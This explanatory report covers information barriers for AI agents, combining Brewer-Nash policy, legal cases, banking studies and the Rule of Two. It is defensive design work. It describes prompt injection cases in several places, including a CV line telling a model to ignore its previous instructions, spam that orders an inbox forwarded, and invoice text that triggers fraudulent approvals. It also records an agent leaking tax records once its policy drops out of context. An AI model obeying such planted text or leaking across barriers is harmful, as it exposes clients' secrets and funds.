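# Information Barriers as a Way to Limit What AI Agents Know and May Do

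## What information barriers are and how they apply to AI agents

An information barrier is a rule, plus the means of enforcing it, that prevents any one party from holding certain combinations of facts or powers. Banks use information barriers to separate the staff who advise a company on a takeover from the staff who trade its shares. Law firms use them when they act for clients whose interests conflict, and armed forces divide secret material so that few people see a whole plan. The facts and powers on each side of a barrier are usually legitimate on their own. An adviser has to know about the bid and a trader has to be able to trade, but problems arise when the same person knows about the bid and can trade the shares.

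In 1989, Brewer and Nash gave computer scientists a formal version of such a rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. They described a market analyst whose firm advises companies and who sees its clients' confidential plans. After reading an oil company's files, the analyst may still advise a bank, because the two do not compete, and may use general market information freely. The analyst may not advise a second oil company, because the advice would draw on a rival's secrets. A colleague who has never opened the first company's files could advise the second, since the restriction depends on what each analyst has already read. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's rules on Chinese walls had the force of law, and in some countries a firm that could show it had enforced the policy had a defence against charges of insider dealing.

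An AI agent could also do the analyst's work. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as those for reading files or sending messages. If the firm has an agent summarise the first oil company's plans on Monday and draft advice for the rival on Tuesday, whether Monday's secrets reach Tuesday's advice depends on how the firm has set the agent up. The Tuesday run may start with no memory of Monday's work, which is impossible for a human analyst. Or it may start with notes saved on Monday, or question another agent that has read the same files. Judging the barrier therefore requires knowing where in the agent information can be held.

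### The parts of an agent

According to *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, an agent system has two basic parts: one or more generative AI models, and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its tools. The system may contain several sub-agents, and its operators may run it with hardly any human supervision. Someone designing a barrier needs to divide the system more finely, into six parts.

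The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it learned in training is available in every run, so if a firm trains a model on client files, later controls on those files won't remove their contents from the model.

The context is the text the model works from at a given moment: its instructions, the user's request, the documents it has opened and the results of earlier steps. Anything in the context can influence anything the model writes next. A session is one run of an agent with its own context, from start to reset.

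AI agents act through tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query or the address and body of an email, and ordinary software carries it out. Many tools sit on outside servers that agents reach through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and it would be unwise to rely on those servers to check requests. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol, of which about 41% exposed tools without any authentication.

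An agent's memory is whatever outlasts the session, and it tends to have more layers than people expect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a system for controlling queries between agents, lists transcripts, daily logs and a search index. If any of these remain after the context is cleared, the agent can still find secrets from earlier sessions.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a tool uses to prove to another system who is making a request. They largely determine the agent's authority, meaning the actions a system permits it to take. They can also make it unclear who is acting. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from company databases, describes agents that send all their queries over one shared service connection, so the database cannot reliably match a query's privileges to the user behind it.

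The last part is the other agents it calls. An agent that assigns work to others and collects their results is an orchestrator, and each helper may have its own context, memory and credentials.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient after review. The agent retrieves the records, processes them locally or through a hosted service, passes the draft to another agent for review and sends the report. Information crosses a boundary at each of these steps, except when the processing is local. Permission to cross one boundary does not imply permission to cross the next, so an agent that is allowed to read a document might still not be allowed to send it.

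### Prompt injection

An outsider can sometimes steer an agent without having access to any part of its system. In prompt injection, the outsider plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. The UK National Cyber Security Centre article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

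Prompt injection is harder to fix than an ordinary bug. It resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from stored data. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, with no built-in difference between an instruction and a document. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give its instructions priority, and both help, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as programmers eliminated SQL injection.

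Recent models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests of its Opus 5 model found no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat worked, compared with 3.77%, or roughly one in 27, of those hidden in content that agents process. An attacker who can send one document can usually send more.

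A designer therefore has to plan for the occasional successful attack, and the damage it can do depends on what data the agent has read and what it has the power to do. David C advises imagining that the attacker has been handed the agent's tools directly. A hijacked agent can leak the oil company's plans only if it has read them and can also send information out, for example by email. The same reasoning applies to harm without an attacker, since NIST also lists uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective among the risks.

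### Three policies for limiting holdings

Banks, accounting departments and armed forces worked out different ways to limit what one party holds, and each can apply to agents.

The Brewer-Nash model, also called the Chinese Wall, decides what a subject may read based on what it has already read. A subject is whatever the policy counts as one party. The firm sorts its data sets into conflict classes, such as "oil companies" and "banks", and a subject may read at most one data set from each class. A new agent may start with any company's files, but once it opens one oil company's files, the system blocks it from any other oil company's files while still letting it read a bank's.

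Separation of duties restricts actions by requiring two or more different parties to take part before something sensitive can happen. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it, so a fraud needs an accomplice. Similarly, an AI agent might prepare a bank transfer that a person or a separately run agent must confirm before the order goes out. The second party adds little protection if it simply accepts the first party's account of what the payment is for.

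A need-to-know compartment is a category of data open only to subjects whose task requires it. An agent that books travel, for example, would get access to the calendar but not the payroll. In the Bell-LaPadula model, the military scheme that Brewer and Nash contrast with their own, a person needs both a high enough clearance and a need-to-know list that covers every category on the document. Someone draws up these lists in advance, so they do not record what has happened since. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The manager cannot tell from the analyst's list of categories whether the analyst has already read a competitor's files.

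All of these depend on what counts as one subject, which is harder to settle for agents. Brewer and Nash insisted that the subject be the human user, because if it were a user together with a program, anyone could read two rival data sets by opening them in two programs. Counting each agent session as a new subject creates the same loophole if the agent's notes carry over between sessions. The agent could read one oil company's data on Monday and the other's on Tuesday, and have both. Treating every copy of the model at the firm as one subject would close the loophole, but once one agent had opened the first oil company's data, all the firm's agents would be shut out of the second's.

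### Why ordinary permissions are not enough

Most computer systems already control access. An ordinary permission determines whether a party may perform a particular operation on a particular item. Because the system checks each request separately, it can decide every one correctly and still allow a combination it should have prevented.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a test case in which permitted actions combine to leak confidential information. A user asks an agent to read an overview document cleared for partners, then a confidential internal quarterly report, and then asks for a summary of both addressed to an external partner. The agent is allowed to read both documents, and sending a partner a summary is ordinary business, but this summary discloses information from the internal report to someone outside the company. Delegated permissions can also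 combine to exceed what the user authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each permitted to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items.

An information barrier has to specify a forbidden combination, which is a set of data, authority and autonomy that no subject may hold in full. Autonomy here means the freedom to act without a person's confirmation. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, limits how many of three risky properties an agent session may have. According to *Data Agents Under Attack*, existing defences for database agents fall short of such a barrier because they check tool calls one at a time and never add up what the session has disclosed.

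Agents also make it harder for administrators to decide which permissions to grant. A payroll program requests the same tables every month, so an administrator can grant it access to only those. Wei and Xiong point out that access control has relied for sixty years on the assumption that trusted code fixes the requests in advance. An agent instead receives a goal and decides what to request as it works. In Zhou and Zhang's report example, one plan processes the approved records locally, while another pulls a larger data set and uploads it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the task. The agent may also change its plan partway through because of something it reads, which an attacker may have planted. An administrator who tries to keep the agent from getting stuck will grant whatever any likely plan might need, and the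 agent will accumulate the access that a barrier is meant to prevent.

### Instructions to the model and barriers outside it

The easiest response is to give the agent a rule such as "Never use one client's information in work for a competitor." This probably prevents many violations, but the rule is only text in the context, where a planted instruction can compete with it. The rule can also drop out of the context, and *Data Agents Under Attack* describes a long session in which query results crowd out the policy until the agent hands over individual tax records that it refused to share at the start. Sometimes the model also lacks the facts it needs to comply. In the summary case above, it could see both documents in full, but neither showed who was allowed to receive it.

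An information barrier for AI agents works through an enforcement point, a program outside the model that permits or refuses each access and action. The model proposes a tool call, the program compares the call with the policy, and the tool runs only if the call passes. Wei and Xiong illustrate this with an agent that may send a summary to Alice but reads a document containing the words "also copy Bob". Even if the agent follows this injected instruction and tries to write to Bob, the enforcement point looks up the recipient, finds no authority to disclose the summary to him, and refuses.

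How much protection this gives depends on the details of the check. If the mail server receives only a credential meaning "may send mail", the message to Bob goes through because the credential omits the restriction to Alice. If the user had approved both Alice and Bob, planted text could still lead the agent to choose Bob. Wei and Xiong prove that text in the agent's data cannot widen the agent's authority, but the proof assumes that every effect passes an enforcement point and that the system has an accurate description of what each tool can do. Outside services often provide no such description, and Wei and Xiong have specified their design but not yet measured it in operation.

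A program that enforces rules about combinations also needs a record of what has already happened. Keeping that record with the agent is risky, because whatever corrupts the agent's context could also corrupt the record. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for enforcing limits across groups of different agents, keeps the record at the enforcement layer. It stores the sensitive values observed by its own instruments, the limits on each agent and earlier decisions, and uses agents' reports about their data only as supporting evidence.

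Fixed logic doesn't suit every rule. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a fixed logical rule, without a language model, to block queries between agents that have no authority to talk to each other. For rules about what a message means, it uses a language model as judge, and that judge's error rate under attack is unknown. It therefore helps to write policies that fixed logic can check. Enforcing "Reveal nothing about the merger" requires judging every sentence the agent writes, whereas enforcing "no session that has opened the merger folder may send mail outside the firm" requires a log of opened folders and a check on the address.

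## How well barriers have worked among people

No enforcement point covers every disclosure between people. A bank can lock its deal files and log who opens them, but it can't check what an adviser tells a trader over lunch. To prevent leaks of that kind, it relies on rules, physical distance and the fear of punishment. Courts have judged how well such arrangements work in particular firms, and economists have searched banks' trading records for signs of leaks. Their findings give some idea of how well a barrier between AI agents might work.

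### What the law requires

US law requires securities firms to have an information barrier but lets them decide much of its design. Under section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, brokers and dealers must establish, maintain and enforce policies to prevent the misuse of material, nonpublic information, meaning facts that would matter to investors but are not yet public. A firm can break this rule just by having a weak barrier. Mondaq's *SEC Cracks Down on Compliance and Surveillance Failures* describes a company that agreed to a $15 million penalty after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged, among other things, that it had not enforced its policies against trades that could involve such misuse. The U.S. Code's *15 USC 80b4a* places a similar duty on investment advisers, requiring written policies "reasonably designed" for the nature of the adviser's business.

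Sacks and Blau (2024), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, list written policies, wall-crossing procedures, and restricted and watch lists as the minimum for a US barrier. A wall-crossing procedure governs how the firm deliberately brings someone over the barrier, for example when a deal needs an analyst's knowledge of an industry. A restricted list names securities that staff may not freely trade, while a watch list names those that the compliance department monitors quietly, because an open ban could reveal that a deal is coming.

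In Europe, a working barrier also serves as a legal defence. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) explain in *Know Your Customer* that Article 9 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank trade a company's shares while its lending department holds inside information about that company, provided that effective internal arrangements keep the information from the traders. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

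English courts apply a stricter standard to professional firms that hold a former client's secrets. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). Since 1983, the accounting firm KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages state funds. Between 1996 and 1998 it also worked for Prince Jefri, the agency's former chairman, mainly on a private lawsuit. Some 168 staff took part, and the firm learned a great deal about the prince's assets and the companies through which he held them. In July 1998, about two months after that work ended, the agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds, which was likely to involve investigating the prince.

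KPMG's barrier looks thorough on paper. The firm barred anyone with confidential knowledge of the prince's affairs from the new team, much as the Brewer-Nash model would. The team worked mostly in Brunei, and in London it had its own file servers and a restricted room in a separate building. KPMG's solicitors held the papers from the earlier work, and the firm deleted the electronic records. The solicitors interviewed the new team, whose members swore that they held none of the prince's secrets. The solicitors also contacted 146 people from the earlier assignments but couldn't trace another 23, who had left the firm. Of the roughly 50 people on the new investigation, 11 had previously done some work for the prince.

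The Lords stopped KPMG from continuing. Once a former client shows that a firm holds relevant secrets and is acting for an opponent, the firm must show there is no risk of the secrets reaching the people on the new work. The case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* quotes Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, as saying that the risk must be real but "need not be substantial". He also adapted a Canadian test that required proof of "all reasonable measures", changing this to "effective" measures, so a firm that has done its best can still fail. KPMG's two teams had large, changing memberships drawn from one department, whose staff were used to working together. According to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), Lord Millett contrasted this one-off barrier with the standing arrangements between departments that good practice requires in financial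 services.

A few months later, the High Court considered whether a barrier built for one occasion could be good enough. In *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), an accounting firm was helping investors sue a second firm and then announced a merger with it. Mr Justice Laddie held that the crucial question was whether the barrier would work, regardless of when the firm had built it. The investors did not have to describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict how people will make mistakes. The merger could go ahead, but until the lawsuits ended, the three accountants who knew the investors' confidential information could not work in the same premises as anyone involved on the other side, or have any professional contact with them. The firm also had to delete its electronic copies of that information, including backups, apart from one set on disks at its solicitors' offices,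 and the investors could send an independent auditor to check its computers. The judge did not restrict social contact, because he thought a leak at a Christmas party was too fanciful to guard against.

### Whether client information leaks inside banks

Economists can't observe a loan officer passing confidential information to a trader, so they look for its effect on trades. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber combined two sets of confidential German records for 2012 to 2017: the trades of all banks with a German licence, and the central bank's register of large loans. Their sample covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and takeovers. They counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans.

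If the barriers held, a relationship bank's traders should have been no better than anyone else at buying before good news and selling before bad. The study compares each bank's trades in the two weeks before an event with other banks' trades before the same event, and with the bank's own trades in same-industry companies it did not lend to. Before unscheduled good news, relationship banks bought 0.20 basis points more of the company's shares than other banks did (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). For a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average, that is about €44,000 of shares. Before unscheduled bad news, they sold 0.07 basis points more.

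A bank trading at random would take the profitable direction both before and after an event 25% of the time, and the banks as a whole did so 25.7% of the time. A lending relationship with the company added 6.2 percentage points when the event was unscheduled and moved the share price by more than 2%. Although these differences are small, Haselmann and colleagues put the extra trading profit at about €400,000 per quarter for each relationship, and at €800,000 in a stricter comparison that isolates the periods when the bank was lending to the company.

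Several results count against the idea that banks had this advantage simply because they understood the industries they lent to. The advantage was largest for news that surprised the market, where general expertise should help least. It was also absent before the lending began and after it ended, though knowledge of an industry should outlast a loan. The most persuasive test used events that involved both a borrower and a company to which the bank did not lend, such as a merger between them. Relationship banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction around these events, but had no such advantage around that company's other news.

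The leak may not require anyone to break a rule. Banking regulation requires a central risk department that sees both lending and trading, and the department sets limits for the traders. If it learns that a borrower is about to announce bad news and tightens the limit on that borrower's shares, the traders can learn something from the limit alone. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks tended to unwind positions that the coming news would have hurt. Changes in limits could explain this, but so could a direct tip. A German law passed in 2013 made banks with large trading operations move them into separate subsidiaries but kept risk management central. The evidence of informed trading was similar before and after the law. An orchestrator that reads every agent's results and assigns the agents' next tasks is in much the same position as the risk department.

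Other evidence suggests that some of the trading was deliberate. Relationship banks built their profitable positions through many small trades, and a bank changed how it traded a company's stock when its lending relationship with that company started or ended. The advantage also disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider trading cases the German regulator publicised in those years involved moves that large.

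Earlier research is divided. In their review, Haselmann and colleagues cite Massa and Rehman (2008) and Bodnaruk and co-authors (2009), who found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from the funds' affiliated banks. Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) found that advisers to target companies traded profitably before takeovers. But Griffin and co-authors (2012) found little sign of leakage when they examined individual trades by the clients and market-making desks of investment banks that advised on deals. They argued that their detailed data cast doubt on studies that infer trades from quarterly reports of holdings.

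That criticism doesn't apply to the German study, which also uses individual trades. Both studies may be right, because Griffin and co-authors examined trading by advisers' clients and market makers, while the German study examined lenders trading for themselves. The German study had no comparison group of banks without barriers, so it cannot show how much information the barriers stopped. Its results do suggest that a legally required barrier can leak regularly, in amounts too small to notice in any one trade. Anyone testing a barrier between agents should therefore look for patterns across many sessions as well as single blatant disclosures.

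### The 2003 settlement over investment research

A barrier can also fail when no secret crosses it. Large investment firms employ research analysts who publish opinions on companies' shares, and bankers who earn fees from the same companies. A banker who wants a company's business has a reason to want a favourable report on it, and can press the analyst for one without seeing the analyst's files.

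In April 2003 the SEC and other US regulators settled with ten of the country's largest investment firms over this kind of pressure. The regulators alleged that bankers had improperly influenced analysts and that some firms had issued fraudulent research. The firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $450 million for independent research. They also had to physically separate their research and banking departments, set research budgets without the bankers' involvement, and keep analysts out of meetings where bankers pitched for business or promoted share offerings. The budget rule mattered because physical separation does little to make analysts independent if their pay depends on the bankers.

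The same problem could arise when one agent checks another's work. The reviewing agent has no salary to protect, but whoever writes its instructions can tell it to be lenient. If the team that wants a payment approved also controls those instructions, or chooses which documents the agent sees, the review gives little protection.

### How agents differ from people

The biggest advantage agents have over people is that a firm can reset them. KPMG could delete its files about Prince Jefri but not what its staff remembered, so it had to rely on their sworn statements. An agent's new session starts without the secrets, unless they remain in its saved memory or the model's training. The order in the merger case covered backups because secrets can remain there too.

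Agents also leave better records than people do. A firm can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends, whereas KPMG's solicitors had to ask 146 people what they had said to colleagues. But a log of what an agent read doesn't show which facts influenced its answer. Complete logs also need their own barrier, because anyone who can read the logs from both sides has both sides' information.

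Copying agents makes barriers easier to maintain in some ways and harder in others. Firms move skilled people between teams because they have few of them, and this movement was one of the reasons KPMG lost. With agents, a firm can give each side its own fresh copy with the same skills. It can also run a copy twice on the same task, once with the secret and once without, and compare the answers, which a bank can't do with a trader. But copies share weaknesses, so a planted instruction that fools one will probably fool others. Agents can also pass on far more than people do. A careless colleague might let slip the name of a takeover target, while an agent can put the whole file into a message or a shared memory.

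Deterrence is much weaker for agents. The German traders' apparent avoidance of the largest price movements suggests that fear of the regulator held back some of the most blatant trades, although it may have made others smaller. The threat of punishment gives the people who run an agent a reason to build a good barrier, but the agent itself can't go to prison or lose its career, so the threat doesn't affect it when it decides what to send. An agent also lacks some of the usual motives for leaking, such as wanting a bonus or owing a friend a favour, but it may still use a secret simply because the secret is in its context and helps with the task. To get an employee to leak, an outsider has to bribe, threaten or deceive that person, while prompt injection may need only a document that the agent will read.

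An agent can read and send files faster than a person can review them, so a supervisor who finds a problem in the log the next morning is usually too late. Barriers among people can rely on deterrence and later investigation, but a barrier among agents has to prevent more leaks beforehand, by keeping the secret out of the session or blocking the action that would release it.

### How law firms treat agents that search client files

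Law firms, which call their barriers ethical walls, already face these choices. Their lawyers use AI tools to index and search the firm's documents, and a search across all client matters (the firm's cases and deals) can bring up files from behind a barrier. 商傳媒's *法律AI恐洩漏機密 律所築防火牆防利益衝突踩紅線* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an article in The National Law Review, sorts firms into three groups. Some are now adopting cloud-based security designed to enforce the barriers, and others are watching the market before they choose. The rest rely on the permissions in their existing document management systems, which may leave gaps once the AI tools also search chat and collaboration software such as Microsoft Teams.

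商傳媒 says the most robust solution is to connect the AI tool to the system where the firm already records its barriers, such as Intapp Walls. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, released a connector to Intapp Walls in July 2026, and its competitor Legora announced closer integration with Intapp in August. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, written for Harvey, Pereyra (2026) says the company's software enforces a firm's barriers when an agent retrieves documents, manages its context and produces output. Pereyra recommends confining each agent to a single matter and having it skip and flag any document it can't confirm belongs there. These claims about the software come from its vendor, and Pereyra offers no test results to support them.

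Professional rules are starting to cover agents too. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, includes a guideline on conflicts of interest and another on agentic AI. It groups the agentic AI guideline with those on supervising lawyers, nonlawyers and vendors.

A simpler approach is to let the AI tool see whatever its user may see. *Datasite & Harvey link deal documents to AI workflows* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes such a connection between Harvey and Datasite, whose software stores documents for mergers and acquisitions. Datasite's permissions carry over, so lawyers can't use Harvey to reach files they couldn't already open. But a lawyer may properly have access to several clients' files, and the agent could then use one client's documents in a draft for another. If the firm later puts up a barrier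 and removes the lawyer's access to a folder, the agent may also still have the notes it saved from that folder.

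## Listing the combinations to forbid

A firm that worries about its agents mixing up clients' secrets needs a policy exact enough for a program to check. It lists the data, authority and autonomy its agents could have, then writes each dangerous combination as a set of items from that list. An agent passes the check only if it has none of these sets in full.

Each item should be something the enforcement point can grant, withhold or detect. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) defined 15 permissions for the office agents of a fictional software company, each matching a credential or control that a real system could apply. Noyan rejected a broad "internal search" permission because no single credential provides it, and separated reading from writing where the risks differ. For example, reading a customer database can lead to a leak, while posting to the company's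 chat lets a hijacked agent impersonate an employee.

A subject with holdings H passes unless H contains every item in some forbidden set F, written F ⊆ H. Losing an item therefore cannot turn a permitted holding into a forbidden one, so the program only has to run the check when a subject is about to gain something.

A forbidden set is also redundant if it contains another forbidden set. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists ten forbidden sets for "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. One set combined reading files, using credentials and sending data over the network, but another already forbade reading files together with sending data. Three of the ten were redundant in this way, and deleting them changed none of the results.

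### An advisory firm with eight items

Consider a firm that advises two competing oil companies and a bank, and uses agents for research, correspondence and payments. Its list has eight items:

- Data: Oil A's files, Oil B's files, Bank A's files, and outside content, meaning text from anyone the firm doesn't trust, such as a web page or an incoming email.
- Authority: sending messages out of the firm, preparing payments, and approving payments.
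- Autonomy: acting unattended, without a person's confirmation.

A subject either has each item or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible holdings. The firm has three worries. An agent that has read both oil companies' files could use one company's secrets when advising the other. An agent that both prepares and approves payments could pay anyone. An agent that has read a client's files could leak them if it also reads outside content, can send messages and acts unattended, because that content could contain planted instructions to send the files away. The last worry applies to each of the three clients, so it requires three forbidden sets, bringing the policy's total to five.

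| Rule added | Holdings removed | Holdings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 |
| Never both oil companies' files | 64 | 192 |
| Never both preparing and approving payments | 48 | 144 |
| Never a client's files with outside content, sending and acting unattended | 15 | 129 |

The total of 129 can be checked by hand. There are eight ways to choose among the three clients' files, and ruling out the two that include both oil companies leaves six. The firm allows three of the four ways to choose among the two payment powers. The other three items (outside content, sending and acting unattended) can combine in eight ways, which gives 6 × 3 × 8 = 144 holdings. The leak rule removes those that have all three of these other items and at least one client's files. Five of the six choices of files include at least one client, and each can go with any of the three payment choices, so the rule removes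 5 × 3 = 15 holdings and leaves 129.

A tester can therefore give the enforcement point all 256 holdings and confirm that it permits exactly these 129. Noyan's 15 permissions would produce 32,768 combinations, which a computer can still check almost instantly. But the test covers only the program's logic, so the barrier will still fail if the program's record of what an agent has read is wrong.

Suppose an agent has read Oil A's files and some web pages, and can send messages with a person confirming each one. If it asks to act unattended, the enforcement point refuses, because that would complete a forbidden set. The firm could let the agent work unattended by removing its ability to send messages, but not by removing its access to Oil A's files, because their contents would still be in its context.

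### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The rule about leaks comes from work on prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, used "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In one case Willison describes, a single tool, GitHub's official connector for agents, supplied all three. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could submit proposed code changes, through which an attacker could extract the private code.

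Vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. But as Willison points out, no vendor can protect users who assemble the combination themselves from different tools. External communication also includes loading an image or clicking a link, because the web address can contain private data. If a firm listed only email under "sending messages out", its policy could pass every test and still let files leak through images and links.

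Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, extends the trifecta beyond data theft. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs [A], having access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and changing state outside the model (such as deleting a file or making a payment) or communicating externally [C]. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't act autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable way to validate its actions.

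Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, which removes [A], or by running it in a test environment with no real data, which removes [B]. The developer can also let the assistant read the real inbox, including spam, but allow it to write only to trusted recipients or to send a draft only after a person has checked it. The assistant can still send mail, but this restriction removes enough of [C] to block the attack.

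An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by using the internet freely, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. In the advisory firm, an agent could research the oil market online and send enquiries unattended, then lose the ability to send before it opens Oil A's files. It can't regain that ability in the same session, because its context may still contain a planted instruction.

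The item "acting unattended" in the advisory firm's policy reflects Meta's exception for human supervision. An agent may combine access to a client's files, outside content and the ability to send data as long as a person confirms its actions. The exception depends on how carefully that person checks, and Meta warns that some users confirm a warning without reading it.

Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, recommended it partly because of a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but researchers who kept adjusting their attacks to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Newer models resist much better, but keeping a forbidden combination from an agent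 gives protection even when an attack succeeds.

### Dangers that need only two properties

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He argued that an agent with this pair can do harm without any private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without [B] could therefore make changes only where they didn't matter much, for example in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

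Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the properties harder to count. The power to approve payments gives an agent both [B], access to a sensitive system, and [C], the ability to change state. A developer who thinks of [B] as "private data" would count only [C], and might then let the agent read invoices from strangers. The simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) had no private data, so the full trifecta could not arise. Its agents still read whatever other agents told them and had tools for committing simulated crimes.

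The advisory firm's policy has the same gap. An agent may read outside content, approve payments and act unattended, as long as it doesn't also prepare payments. A line planted in an invoice could cause it to approve a fraudulent payment that someone else had prepared. The firm can close the gap by forbidding the combination of reading outside content, approving payments and acting unattended. Seven of the 129 permitted holdings contain this combination. Six of them lack the power to send, one for each permitted choice of client files, and the seventh has that power but no client files. Removing all seven leaves 122.

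The firm still lets an agent approve a payment after reading outside content if a person confirms the payment. A stricter rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) permits a consequential action only if no untrusted content has influenced the decision to take it. To apply that rule, the system has to track what content influenced each decision, whereas the firm's rule needs only a record of what the agent has read.

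Another difficulty with the email example is that untrusted spam and private email arrive in the same inbox. In annotations to Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, a security practitioner asks how a developer is supposed to separate them. In the firm's terms, opening a mailbox that contains a client's confidential messages can add two items at once, the client's files and outside content. The policy can handle this if the enforcement point records both, but the person who grants "read email" may think of it as one permission.

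### Conflicts that don't fit into classes

The rule against holding both oil companies' files can be written equally well as a Brewer-Nash conflict class. Every company in a class conflicts with every other, which suits companies that all compete in one market. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, argued that conflicts of interest don't always have this structure because they need not be transitive. If X conflicts with Y and Y conflicts with Z, X doesn't necessarily conflict with Z. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, explain Lin's point with two readers who each have a conflict of interest with the same author but may have none with each other.

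*Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Gupta, 2009), a student project that Lin supervised, uses the Cold War as an example of a relation that is not transitive. The United States was in a cold war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union with the United Kingdom. If the relation were transitive, the United States and the United Kingdom would have been in a cold war with each other.

The Brewer-Nash model can't represent some sets of conflicts between companies, because it puts each company's files in exactly one conflict class and lets an agent read only one company's files per class. Suppose a firm advises an oil company, a solar company and a conglomerate that competes with both, while the oil and solar companies don't compete with each other. If all three are in one class, an agent that has read the oil company's files can't read the solar company's, although the two have no conflict. If the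 conglomerate shares a class with only the oil company, an agent may read the files of both the conglomerate and the solar company, which do conflict.

A list of conflicting pairs avoids both mistakes, because the firm forbids only combining the conglomerate's files with the oil company's or the solar company's. Of the eight possible combinations of the three companies' files, including holding none, the list allows five. Putting all three companies in a single class allows four. Leaving the solar company out of the class allows six, including the dangerous combination of the conglomerate's and the solar company's files.

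Capozucca and colleagues think Brewer and Nash probably knew that conflicts could be more general but kept their model simple so that they could compare it with Bell-LaPadula. A later version of the policy, for the Unix operating system, stores conflicts in a matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of data sets. A firm with 100 clients would have to consider 4,950 pairs to fill in the matrix, but would make only 100 decisions if it assigned each client to a class. To reduce the work, it could use classes for markets in which everyone competes and add separate pairs for clients such as the conglomerate.

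Pairs can't express every danger, however. The leak rule applies only when four items occur together, and forbidding every pair among them would stop an agent from reading a client's files unattended, even if it had no way to send anything. If forbidden sets can be any size, one policy can cover classes, pairs and longer combinations.

### Whose holdings to count

How strict the list is depends on whose holdings the firm adds together. Meta counts holdings by session, which suits prompt injection because a reset clears planted text from the context. But saved memory can carry holdings into the next session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a user's private budget in one session, keeps it in persistent memory, and reveals it to a different user in the next. An agent could also read Oil A's files and a malicious web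 page in one session, save notes, and then open the notes in another session where it sends messages unattended. Neither session breaks the leak rule unless the firm counts the notes as part of what the later session has read.

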